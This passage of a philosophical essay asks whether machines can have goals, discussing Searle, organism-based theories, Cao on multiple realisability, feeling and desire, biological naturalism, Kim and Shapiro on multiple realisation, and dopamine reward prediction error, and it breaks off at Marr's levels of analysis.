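Searle thinks machines can have minds, since he regards human beings as machines. He thinks an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would have a mind too, and that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He calls this an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He requires that the machine have causal powers equal to those with which the brain produces intentionality.

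Searle says that this condition follows trivially from the fact that brains produce mental states. If brains cause desires, anything else that causes desires must share the brain's power to cause them. But he doesn't say what that power consists of, so the condition doesn't help us decide which machines have it. He is clearer about why we credit dogs with mental states. We can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He would also attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a person, until he learned that it was just running a program.

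Functionalists agree that a program printed on paper doesn't want anything. Their claim is about a machine that runs the program, and that machine has physical causes and effects. Searle replies that the only power the program adds to the machine is the power to produce the program's next stage. That might be enough for a goal. If the next stage turns a robot's motors towards a tap, and would have turned them elsewhere had the tap been dry, the program is helping to guide behaviour towards an end.

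To show that going through the right stages is not enough for understanding, Searle describes a man who opens and closes valves so that water pipes copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. Many people share this intuition, but as with Block's little men, it is less persuasive as a reason to deny that such a system could pursue a goal.

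### Living things and what is at stake

Jonas started from metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing maintains itself. In a line that Seth quotes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Jonas wrote that an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". A cell soon dies if it stops maintaining itself, unlike a stone, which can persist without doing anything.

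The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same feature as self-production, or autopoiesis. A system is self-producing if a network of processes inside it continually remakes its parts and maintains a boundary between it and its surroundings. Seth contrasts a cell with a car factory, which turns raw materials into cars but does not produce itself.

Living things are also precarious, which means that the processes that make them up would run down if they stopped supporting one another. A cell's membrane holds in the chemicals that make the membrane, so if either fails, the other soon does too. The philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo have developed these ideas into an account of why living things have purposes. In outline, the argument is:

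1. A system has goals of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if its existence depends on what it does.
3. A stone, a thermostat or an ordinary computer continues to exist whatever it does.
4. So none of these has goals of its own.

Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium uses it to make more of itself. A thermostat is no worse off if it fails and the room freezes, though the people in the room suffer. Di Paolo adds that self-production is all or nothing, so it can't explain how an organism could be doing badly while still alive. He therefore also requires adaptivity, which is an organism's ability to detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and move away from them. A bacterium does this when it swims to richer water before it starves.

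Historical theories have the awkward result that Swampman has no goals when he first appears. This view avoids that result because he would have a metabolism, and so something to lose, from his first moment.

Goals that do nothing to keep an animal alive are a problem for the second premise. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes the male funnel-web spider, which can spend decades in a den ambushing prey but has to leave and face the uncertainties outside to mate. A spider that only kept itself going would stay in the den and leave no offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea at a particular time and never find out whether it worked. Godfrey-Smith uses these examples against a theory about prediction, but they count equally against the view that all goals derive from self-maintenance. People also pursue goals that don't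 help keep them alive, such as finishing a novel or going on hunger strike.

An organism theorist can reply that only self-maintaining things have goals, even though many of their goals have nothing to do with survival. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the second premise with little support. If a woman's wish to finish her novel does not aim at her survival, we need a reason to think that a being with no need to survive could not have a similar wish.

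Self-production doesn't seem to be enough for wanting either. A tree makes its own parts and would fall apart without its metabolism, and drought is bad for it, but few people would say it wants rain. If it doesn't, then things can be good or bad for an organism that has no desires. The argument still has to explain why a system couldn't have desires unless things could be good or bad for it.

Another possible view is that computers have goals but don't care about them. AI-Humanity's *Desire homuncularism* contrasts an AI system that is indifferent to its goals, and so more like a tool, with one that has "skin in the game" and is more likely to fight for them. On this description, the indifferent system still has goals. Organism theorists would have to deny this, or accept that their argument is about caring, not about having goals.

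### A robot that has to keep itself going

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock to charge. If it never gets there, its battery runs flat and it stops, but someone can charge it next year and it will work as before. A more capable robot might replace its own worn wheels and motors with factory-made parts. A third, hypothetical robot is made of materials that decay within days. It collects scrap and rebuilds every part of itself, including its casing, its computer and the tools it uses for rebuilding.

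| System | Makes its own parts? | What happens if it stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that recharges itself | No | It stays intact and can restart |
| Robot that replaces worn parts | No, but it fits them | It wears out slowly |
| Robot that rebuilds all its parts | Yes | It falls apart within days |
| Bacterium | Yes | It usually dies |

The robot that rebuilds all its parts is self-producing and precarious, and if it also monitors its own condition, it has adaptivity. On the organism view, it would then have something at stake, even though it contains no cells. Seth also accepts that life might not need to be carbon-based. He thinks synthetic biology has come closest to a designed system that produces itself, but he points out that biologists have so far modified existing cells, not made them from scratch.

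The example also shows how heavily the argument depends on precariousness. The robot with factory parts and the robot that rebuilds itself could search for scrap, avoid cliffs and plan their routes in the same way. If only the robot that rebuilds itself has goals, an engineer could give a machine goals partly by making it out of worse materials. The line between living things and machines is also not completely sharp. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with hardly any metabolism and revive when conditions improve, rather like a robot with a flat battery.

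The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues argue that agency is not computational, so they would still object to the self-building robot if an ordinary program controlled it. An algorithm works on a problem that someone has already defined. A chess program, for example, starts with a board, a list of legal moves and a definition of winning. An organism's surroundings, by contrast, have endlessly many features, and it has to pick out the ones that matter to it before it can solve any problem. An algorithm for doing this would need its own definition of what matters, which someone would again have to supply. Jaeger and his colleagues think that living things can do it because of the way they produce and maintain themselves, and that no algorithm could fully capture how.

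Suppose a new kind of dust begins to corrode the robot's joints, and none of its sensors can detect the dust. If the robot has a fixed program that doesn't cover corrosion, it will go on as before until it breaks. But a bacterium is in much the same position when it meets a poison it has no receptor for. A machine that learns can also pick out features that nobody listed for it, as AlexNet did with pictures of pandas.

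Jaeger and his colleagues could answer that engineers still chose AlexNet's pictures, its categories and its measure of success. But evolution gave the bacterium its receptors, so it isn't obvious that the bacterium defines its own problems any more than the machine does. Jaeger and his colleagues may well be right that nobody could write down a complete definition of what is relevant to an organism. It doesn't follow that a machine would need such a definition to have goals, since the bacterium doesn't need one.

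### Roles that only biological material could fill

Cao (2022), a functionalist, asks in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* what it would take to fill the roles that functionalists describe. Her argument does not depend on anything being at stake. Many functionalists have relied on a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip has the same inputs and outputs as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves as before. Cao argues that neurons do far more than the thought experiment assumes.

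A neuron sends all-or-nothing electrical pulses, but it also responds to chemicals such as nitric oxide. This gas passes freely through cell membranes, so it is not confined to the connections between neurons. As Seth explains, a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an unfeasible number of places. A neuron also changes its own internal state, and Cao counts these changes as part of its output because they affect how it will respond later. The replacement would have to match those changes at the right speed. Non-neuronal cells called astrocytes help to regulate the connections between neurons. Even ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, carries signals, so an engineer could not change the brain's energy supply without affecting its signalling.

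Cao attributes this entanglement to evolution. Once a part exists, other parts come to depend on it, and each new dependency limits what could replace it. A single-purpose device such as a mousetrap is therefore a poor guide to what could replace an evolved part.

Cao argues that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a huge amount of computation. Even if a computer can carry out any calculation in theory, it may be unable to calculate all these effects in the time and space available. Her argument is therefore about what is possible under our laws of nature.

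This argument doesn't assume that biology matters for its own sake. Cao points out that the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but that probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green brain is impossible, even though being green would not itself prevent something from having a mind. Silicon might be ruled out in the same way. Functionalism would still be true, but it would not follow that chips could replace neurons.

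Whether Cao's argument applies to goals depends on how much a goal's functional role includes. Her doubts are mainly about the whole collection of states and processes in a typical organism's brain. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions. Her argument is therefore a serious problem for the view that a machine could want food exactly as a dog does, but a smaller one for the view that a machine could have some goal or other.

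Cao could allow different people to share a desire by choosing a level of detail that all human brains have in common, such as signalling with nitric oxide. She would then need to show that nitric oxide is part of what it is to want coffee, not just part of how humans come to want it. We don't need to know anything about the gas to predict that a man who wants coffee will walk to the café. Cao would answer that functionalists never had a right to assume that psychology is independent of biology, since that is an empirical question. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the question open for each kind of goal.

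### Whether wanting requires feeling

Someone could grant that a robot has all the right inner states and still say that it wants nothing, because it feels nothing. This view has some plausibility. Suppose a woman says she wants to see the sea, but she feels nothing when she thinks about it, isn't disappointed when the trip is cancelled, and wouldn't have enjoyed it. Most people would doubt that she ever wanted to go.

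Feeling also seems to explain why reaching a goal matters to an animal. Hunger is unpleasant, and eating relieves it. Without the unpleasantness, there would perhaps be only a body moving towards food. Seth proposes that emotional experiences feel good or bad because they help to regulate the body. If so, feeling and the pursuit of what the body needs are closely connected in animals like us, although something built differently might have one without the other.

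The usual reply is that many desires are not felt. A medical student still wants to be a doctor while she is asleep. A man may insist that he doesn't care what his father thinks, yet choose his career, house and hobbies to win his father's approval. His friends can see this, but he feels no longing for approval. If he still wants his father's approval, a desire does not have to be felt.

A defender can make the weaker claim that only a creature that can feel has desires, even if it doesn't feel each of them. The student and the man both meet this condition, since the student would be pleased to qualify and the man would be delighted if his father praised him. Searle later held, similarly, that an unconscious state of any kind counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

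Unconscious desires do not refute this weaker claim, since the people who have them can also feel, but they make it harder to defend. The man's wish for approval has guided his choices for years without his feeling it, so the feeling can't be what guided them. If his father dies without ever praising him, and he never feels the delight, the defender has to explain why a delight that never occurred made the difference between wanting approval and merely acting as if he did.

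Feeling is even less central to intention. A woman who has promised to help a colleague move house may dread the day, but she hires a van, turns down a lunch and sets her alarm. Bratman explains her intention in terms of plans and commitments, which don't have to feel like anything. Someone who thinks goals need feeling might reply that she made the promise because she cares about her colleague, and that a being that cared about nothing would have no reason to plan. Feeling would then be the source of our ends, even if it isn't part of every state involved in pursuing them. But a machine without feeling could get its ends from engineers or training. Whether those ends would be the machine's own is the problem of derived goals again.

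### Recent arguments about consciousness

Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Block have recently argued that consciousness may depend on biology. Their arguments apply directly to desires if wanting requires feeling. Otherwise, only some of their claims are relevant to goals.

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He says his positive arguments for this view apply specifically to consciousness. He adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Because he takes intelligence to concern what a system can do, he thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as the real thing. He therefore has no general objection to goal-directed computers, although his definition leaves open whether they want anything.

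Seth also doubts that what brains do can be separated from what they are made of. One reason is that brains may perform "mortal" computation, which cannot be separated from the hardware that carries it out. We can move ordinary software between computers because they constantly correct small errors, but this uses energy. Brains use so little energy that Seth thinks any computation they perform is probably mortal. If he is right, nobody could copy a person's goals onto a computer as we copy a file, though the computer could still acquire goals in some other way.

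Seth also relies on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce its errors, either by correcting the prediction or by acting to make it come true. In regulating the body, a prediction can therefore serve as a target, like the setting of a thermostat. Godfrey-Smith welcomes biological naturalism but thinks predictive processing is the wrong basis for it. He argues that action is for getting things done, whether or not the results are predictable, and that his spider would have a more predictable life if it never left its den. If he is right, we can't explain all goals as predictions, in animals or machines, but biology might still matter for some other reason.

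In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* (2026), Godfrey-Smith connects consciousness with electrical oscillations across cell membranes in living brains, and argues that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. To extend this proposal to goals, he would need to show either that wanting requires consciousness or that guiding action towards an end also requires the oscillations.

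Block's argument in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) relies on the difference between a role and what fills it, its realiser. As SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarises it, Block thinks many theories of consciousness overlook the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological processes underlying the brain's computations. If so, a machine could carry out the same computations without being conscious. Pelczar notes in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that Cao thinks biology may perform functions that nothing else can, whereas Block thinks it contributes something that is not a function. If having a goal is just filling a role, that contribution can't be necessary for having one. SelfAwarePatterns objects that Block names no mechanism, and that the underlying biological processes may themselves turn out to be computational.

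Seth's critics have also questioned how much his argument rules out. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as one reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that we should not expect conscious aliens to share our exact chemistry. He says that once we allow some differences in material, anyone who excludes computer chips has to explain why that difference matters. The same applies to goals. Someone who thinks that a Martian could be hungry but a robot could not has to explain what the Martian's chemistry does for its hunger that the robot's parts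 could not.

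## Whether mental states are in fact multiply realised

Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that an octopus and a mammal could both be hungry while their brains were in different states, but he had little neuroscientific evidence. Since the 1990s, critics have compared real nervous systems and argued that clear cases of multiple realisation are much rarer than he supposed. A well-established case in animals would show that the same mental state can be realised in at least some different physical ways. Without such cases, there is less evidence to support the view that silicon machines can have goals.

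### Identities for one kind of creature

In a 1969 review of the book that contained Putnam's paper, Lewis replied that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Later philosophers supported his reply with an example from physics, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, the molecules can only vibrate in place, so its temperature is a different quantity. A vacuum can have a temperature too, though it contains no molecules. Temperature is still a textbook example of successful reduction, in which each identity holds for one sort of system.

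Kim (1992) generalised this idea in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. He proposed that anything with a mental state belongs to some physical type whose members are in that mental state exactly when they are in a certain physical state. He argued for this by imagining an engineer who wants to build a system with a particular psychology. She has to know which physical state will produce pain in her system and that pain won't occur without it, since otherwise she could not control when the system was in pain. So even a functionalist engineer needs an identity, or something close to one, between pain and a physical state of her system.

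These types may have to be very narrow. After damage to the left side of the brain, the right side can sometimes take over language, so even in one person, a mental state might be identical to one type of brain state before a stroke and another afterwards. Kim allows for this, but an identity that holds only for one person for a limited time has little scientific value.

### Kim's argument from jade

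Kim also thought that multiple realisation would do more damage to psychology than its supporters had noticed. He compared pain with jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They no longer have good evidence that all jade is green, because they have never examined nephrite.

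One objection is that we could divide any kind in this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet we still treat African emeralds as evidence about the rest. Kim answers that all emeralds are alike in the respects that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not, and that observations support predictions about new cases only when the new cases resemble the old ones.

Suppose psychologists have thoroughly confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. If Martians feel pain through a completely different mechanism, we have no reason to expect the same reaction from them. Functionalists themselves accept that such regularities hold because of how the underlying mechanism works. Kim concludes that there could be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no science of pain in general. The more varied the realisers are, the less we can predict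 from knowing that something is in pain.

A functionalist could include the anxiety in the definition of pain. Every Martian in pain would then, by definition, become anxious, but we would still have to examine the Martians to find out whether any were in pain.

Aizawa and Gillett reply in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences* that Kim is wrong to assume that a realiser belongs to the same individual as the state it realises and has the same causal powers. Gillett calls this the "flat" view of realisation and contrasts it with a "dimensioned" view, on which the properties of a thing's parts realise a property of the whole. Their example is a channel in the membrane of a neuron that lets potassium ions through quickly and keeps other ions out. No single protein can do this. When the electrical charge nearby changes, the channel's proteins shift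 position and together form a gate. A different set of proteins could form a gate that behaved the same way, and what we learned about the first gate would then apply to the second.

This is a good answer to the claim that different realisers must produce different powers. It leaves open whether the brains of different animals are in fact like two gates that behave identically or like jadeite and nephrite.

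### Coarse descriptions of minds, fine descriptions of brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), suspected that philosophers had been comparing mental states roughly and brain states finely. Philosophers call an octopus and a human hungry because both look for food, but count their brains as different because of fine anatomical details. By that standard, no two human brains are the same either. If we describe hunger just as finely, recording what each animal will eat, how long it will search and what makes it stop, the octopus and the human are in different psychological states too. Bechtel and Mundale claimed that when we describe both mental states and brain states in the same amount of detail, types of mental state correspond to types of brain state.

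They also appealed to how neuroscientists work. Most of what we know about human vision comes from studying monkeys and cats, and it would be strange to study a macaque's visual cortex to understand ours if the two realised vision in unrelated ways. Kenneth Aizawa answers that multiple realisation does not rule out such comparisons. Someone who knows how a petrol engine works will learn about a diesel engine faster than someone who knows neither, even though the two engines ignite their fuel differently.

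Aizawa and Gillett think we can find multiple realisation within our own species. They point to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel passed a microelectrode through this area and found cells that responded to lines at different angles, in an arrangement that varied from one animal to the next. A later study of normal macaques found that the bands of cells serving each eye also vary in size. Even in a single adult animal, a small percentage of the spines that receive signals from other neurons appear or vanish over a few months. If all these animals see in the same way, then different circuits can realise the same kind of seeing.

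Aizawa and Gillett concede that nobody has yet traced how these variations affect the causal powers of the neurons and, through them, a particular psychological ability. The variation certainly exists, but it may not affect how the cortex works.

### Shapiro's corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro made this worry precise in *Multiple Realizations* (2000). He denied that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are different realisations of a corkscrew, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and nothing else about them matters for the job. A waiter's corkscrew and a two-armed one are better candidates for different realisations, because the first has a single hinged lever that braces against the rim of the bottle, while the second has a pair of levers that rise as the screw goes in and lift the cork when pushed down.

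Shapiro then posed a dilemma about two things that perform the same function. If they do it through the same properties, they are one realisation, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. If they do it through quite different properties, few laws will apply to both, and those few will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. We then have little reason to treat them as a single scientific kind.

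The dilemma is most convincing in extreme cases. One-lever and two-lever corkscrews both exchange distance for force, so a longer handle makes either easier to use, which is a useful generalisation about two different mechanisms. Shapiro could reply that they are the same realisation with respect to leverage, but then whether something is multiply realised depends on which generalisation we are interested in.

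In *The Multiple Realization Book*, published in 2016, Polger and Shapiro turned these ideas into four conditions. In simplified form, things of types A and B are different realisers of a kind if:

1. one science or system of classification puts A and B in the same kind;
2. another puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that make them different in the second classification are among those that make them the same in the first;
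4. this difference is not just the sort of variation found among individuals within the shared kind.

Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because their colour isn't part of what makes them corkscrews. Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths meet the third condition but fail the fourth. Polger and Shapiro summarise their requirement as the two things being "differently the same".

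Aizawa objects that Polger and Shapiro's conditions exclude a common and important pattern, in which a change in one part makes up for a change in another. His example is the reflex that turns our eyes to keep an image steady when we move our heads. As a child's head grows, the reflex has to keep adjusting to produce the same result. In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Polger and Shapiro reply that multiple realisation was supposed to prevent reduction, and that nobody has ever thought this sort of variation does so.

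That is reasonable in a dispute about reduction, but the question about machines is whether a state can stay the same when the parts that produce it change. Compensating changes are evidence on that question whether or not we call them multiple realisation.

### What the animals show

Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, which makes their eyes a favourite example of multiple realisation. Mark Couch argued in 2004 that the eyes fail Shapiro's test because they don't do quite the same thing. They have different visual pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. The eyes share a function only if we describe them roughly, and a description that rough gives us no reason to insist on their physical differences.

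Insects' compound eyes, which have many small lenses where our camera eyes have one, are a harder case for the critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that the two kinds of eye were a case of multiple realisation. By 2016 they had accepted that they were, according to the BSPS review of their book, *The Multiple Realization Book*. The example therefore passes the test, at least in its later form, but eyes are organs, not mental states. Nobody has compared the neural basis of hunger in octopuses and mammals closely enough to settle Putnam's own example.

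The critics' best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from research on memory. John Bickle focuses on consolidation, which turns a short-term memory into a lasting one. Experiments on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have all implicated the same chain of molecules inside neurons, which ends with a protein called CREB that switches on certain genes. By altering one protein in the chain, researchers have produced animals that learn normally and remember for a short time but form no long-term memories. Bickle expects to find many more shared mechanisms, because evolution rarely changes molecules that cells depend on.

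At this level, consolidation fails Shapiro's test for multiple realisation because the animals do the same thing in the same way. Aizawa replies that the proteins differ between species, but these differences may matter no more than the difference between steel and aluminium. A better objection is that the chain of molecules is only one part of remembering. The same chain helps to preserve a fly's memory of an odour and a mouse's memory of a maze, so what each animal remembers must depend on which neurons are involved and how they are connected, and these can differ greatly even when the molecules are the same.

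Janet Levin (2016), in her review *The Multiple Realization Book*, describes how Polger and Shapiro divide memory into several psychological kinds, each with its own physical basis. They defend this by pointing out that psychologists already make such divisions, but acknowledge that it may seem to sacrifice generality to save the identity theory. Levin finds the strategy sound in principle, but she worries that, on their view, identities between mental and neural states may be too easy to establish.

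Neural plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, is weaker evidence for multiple realisation than it once seemed. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted nerve fibres in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could still see, apparently with a part of the brain that normally handles sound, but less well than normal ferrets. Their auditory cortex had also partly reorganised itself to resemble a visual cortex. The experiment therefore doesn't show the same ability realised by different brain structures, because the ferrets' vision was worse and, where they did see well, their brains had become more like those of normal ferrets.

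The best evidence that different neural mechanisms can produce the same result comes from crustaceans. In lobsters and crabs, a small circuit of neurons produces the steady rhythm that drives the stomach muscles used to filter food. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They reduced it to three model neurons and seven connections, with five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection. Combining these in every possible way gave 20,250,000 circuits.

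About a fifth of the circuits produced roughly the right rhythm. A stricter comparison with recordings from real lobsters left 452,516, or 2.2 per cent. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms even though their connections and the electrical properties of their neurons were very different. A weak connection in one place could make up for a strong one elsewhere.

These circuits meet Polger and Shapiro's first three conditions, since they share a rhythm but differ in the properties that generate it. Whether they meet the fourth is disputable, because the differences could be called individual variation within a single type of circuit. Marder's group has found that in real crabs the same neuron can have several times as many ion channels of a given type in one animal as in another, so the variation is not just a product of the simulation. But later experiments support Kim. Crabs whose rhythms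 look alike at ordinary temperatures can lose them in different ways when the water becomes too hot. Generalisations about the shared rhythm therefore hold only within limits, beyond which what happens depends on which circuit an animal has. A stomach rhythm is also very different from a mental state. At most, the simulation makes it more plausible that larger circuits realise hunger or memory in different ways too.

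Crows can make tools and plan ahead, abilities we associate with minds, but no bird has a neocortex, the layered sheet of neurons that covers most of a mammal's forebrain. Biologists once thought that a bird's forebrain consisted almost entirely of structures for instinctive behaviour. The Avian Brain Nomenclature Consortium rejected that view in *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution* (2005) and described a large region, the pallium, that functions much like the mammalian cortex. It contains clusters of neurons instead of layers, a contrast that Polger and Shapiro discuss in *Bird Brains* (2017).

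One part of the bird's pallium seems to serve the same functions as our prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. According to *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (2021), the two areas do not descend from a common ancestral structure, but they carry out these functions "by similar neurobiological means". Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons per gram of pallium as mammals, and their pallium contains more than half of all their neurons, compared with about 19 per cent in primates. More recent work has strengthened the case for separate origins. The blog post *mammals and birds took different paths* (2025) collects several papers from that year, some of which argue that the two groups evolved similar sensory circuits independently.

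Independent evolution is not proof of multiple realisation, because Shapiro's test concerns how a thing works and not where it came from. Two inventors who had never met could design the same corkscrew. If birds and mammals plan with similar circuits, layers and clusters may be two ways of packing the same machinery, and the example fails the test. It passes if the arrangement changes how the circuits work without changing what they achieve. Polger and Shapiro deny that it is a case of multiple realisation, but there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether they are right.

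### The reward prediction error

None of these examples is a goal. The nearest thing to a direct comparison between an animal and a machine in this respect comes from research on reward. The maze learner, the program described earlier that learned to turn right at the first junction, improved its estimates by calculating an error, the difference between what it got and what it had expected. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that some neurons in monkeys seemed to signal the same quantity. They call it the reward prediction error:

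δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V is the reward the animal expects from a situation onwards, while r and γ are the reward and the discount, as in the maze. Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey receives a drop of juice worth 1. To keep the sums simple, let γ be 1, let the monkey learn half of each error, and let it expect 0.6 when it sees the light. When the juice arrives, nothing more is due to follow, so:

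δ = 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4

The monkey adds half of this to its estimate, and the light is now worth 0.8. On the next trial, the rule makes these predictions:

| Event | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on unexpectedly | 0 + 0.8 − 0 | +0.8 |
| The juice then arrives | 1 + 0 − 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Or the juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 0.8 | −0.8 |

As the monkey learns, the positive error moves from the juice to the light. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), using recordings from neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Before training, the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

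In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning, which a correlation of this sort does not show. Rats learned that a cue predicted sugar water, and the researchers then added a second cue alongside it. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because the first already predicts the reward. When the researchers artificially activated the dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, creating an error signal that would normally be absent, the rats did learn about the second cue.

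Other findings fit the prediction-error account of dopamine less well. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times and reported in 2022 that the dopamine response to each drop grew with experience. They argued that a prediction error should not grow in this way, and proposed that dopamine helps animals work out what caused a reward. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the prediction-error account. They gave mice extra rewards between trials and found that the dopamine signals matched a prediction-error model, provided the model also represented the time between trials, and did not match the rival theory.

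Kent Berridge's objection bears more directly on goals. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in certain brain regions stop seeking food and will starve unless fed, yet they still show the usual signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. Berridge concludes that dopamine makes an animal want things in the moment, apart from any role it has in learning.

If an engineer removes the error signal from a trained maze-learning program, it stops improving but still heads for the exit, whereas a rat without dopamine stops heading for the food. The rat and the program share a state if we describe the two signals only as errors that adjust expectations, but not if we include everything dopamine does in a rat. Bechtel and Mundale raised this problem of grain, and here it arises for a mechanism that scientists understand unusually well.

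Even at the coarser grain, the error they share is a signal that helps to shape what an animal or a program pursues, and is not itself a goal. A student's exam results may likewise change what she studies without being her ambition.

### Whether "goal" supports the same predictions

Kim's jade argument suggests a practical test. If "goal" picks out a single kind in animals and machines, what we learn about goals in rats should help us predict what machines will do.

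Some predictions transfer from rats to programs. Rats learn little about a second cue when the first already predicts the reward, and a program that learns from prediction errors should do the same. We can expect this because the rat and the program use a similar rule, not because it follows from the meaning of "goal". Other predictions don't transfer. A rat that has just eaten wants food less, and a frightened rat may ignore food altogether, but nothing in the maze learner corresponds to a full stomach or to fear.

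In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When the rats could next press the lever, they pressed it less, although pressing had never made them ill and no pellets appeared during the test. The rats seem to have known that pressing the lever produced pellets, and to have pressed less because they no longer wanted them.

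Suppose an engineer removes the reward at the exit of the maze. After three runs, the learner's estimates were 4.5 for turning right and 8.75 for going forward to the exit. On the fourth run, it turns right as usual. It has not yet reached the exit without finding a reward, so it uses the old value of going forward to update its estimate for turning right, which rises to about 6.2. It will need several more unrewarded runs before it changes its route.

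So these rats fit the simple generalisation that an agent stops pursuing a thing once it has lost its value, but this program does not. Adams also found, however, that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the pellets had made them ill. They had formed a habit, and in that respect they behaved like the maze learner. The program with a complete map of the maze is more like the rats with less training, because it would choose a new route as soon as someone told it that the exit was worthless.

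Kim is right that the word "goal" covers states that support different predictions, and scientists may do better to divide them. The lever experiment suggests a division between systems that act on what they currently expect from an outcome and systems that repeat what has worked before. Both groups include animals and programs, so this division does not separate animals from machines.

### If the premise fails

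If the critics are right about every animal, and no mental state has more than one realiser in Shapiro's sense, the argument for machine goals loses its support from biology. Nobody can then cite the octopus as evidence that goals don't depend on what realises them.

Even if all the animals compared realised hunger in the same way, it would not follow that machines cannot have goals. These animals all have nerve cells, many with the same molecular machinery, which they inherited from common ancestors. They might realise hunger in one way because evolution had only one set of parts to work with. A survey of animals cannot show whether other parts would work. Kim's identities, like Lewis's, are also compatible with machines having goals.

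The critics' own standard further weakens the conclusion. By that standard, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one can be the same realisation. Similarly, a computer might share whatever properties of a brain matter for having a goal, and it would then have the goal without multiple realisation. Polger and Shapiro make a similar point about machine minds. According to Levin, they think it begs the question to assume that a machine with a psychology like ours would differ from our brains in any relevant way. Levin replies that if silicon can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the identity theory has become so liberal that it is hard to distinguish from the view it opposes.

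To show that machines cannot have goals, someone would need to identify the state that realises goals in animals, show that nothing could have a goal without it, and show that no machine could be in that state. Cao's doubts about silicon neurons are relevant to the third step. The comparative evidence does not establish the first two, even if every proposed case of multiple realisation fails.

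## Whether goals are like arithmetic and speech recognition

Comparing one animal with another cannot show whether something without nerve cells could have a goal. But machines already share some abilities with brains. People add numbers, and so do pocket calculators. People turn the sounds of a conversation into words, and so does the dictation software on a phone. If brains and machines can share these abilities, perhaps they can share goals too. Philosophers have usually discussed arithmetic and speech separately, so this version of the argument is a reconstruction:

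1. Brains and machines can both add, and both can recognise speech.
2. So neither ability depends on living tissue.
3. Having a goal is like these abilities in the respects that matter.
4. So having a goal does not depend on living tissue either.

Early researchers in artificial intelligence hoped to program a machine to respond to the world as a person does. According to an article in Scientific American in January 1990, their symbol-manipulating machines had solved problems in arithmetic and algebra, played chess and engaged in simple dialogue. The researchers still had to identify the far more complicated function that governs a person's responses, and then write a program to compute it. On that view, pursuing a goal would be one more thing to compute. The argument above claims less, but it still depends on the third premise.

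### Marr's cash register

Two machines can do the same thing in more than one sense. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. *Marr's Levels of Analysis* applies them to his example of a cash register:

| Level | Question | The cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why that? | Addition |
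| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | It adds the right-hand digits first and carries if they come to more than 9 |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Wires and transistors |
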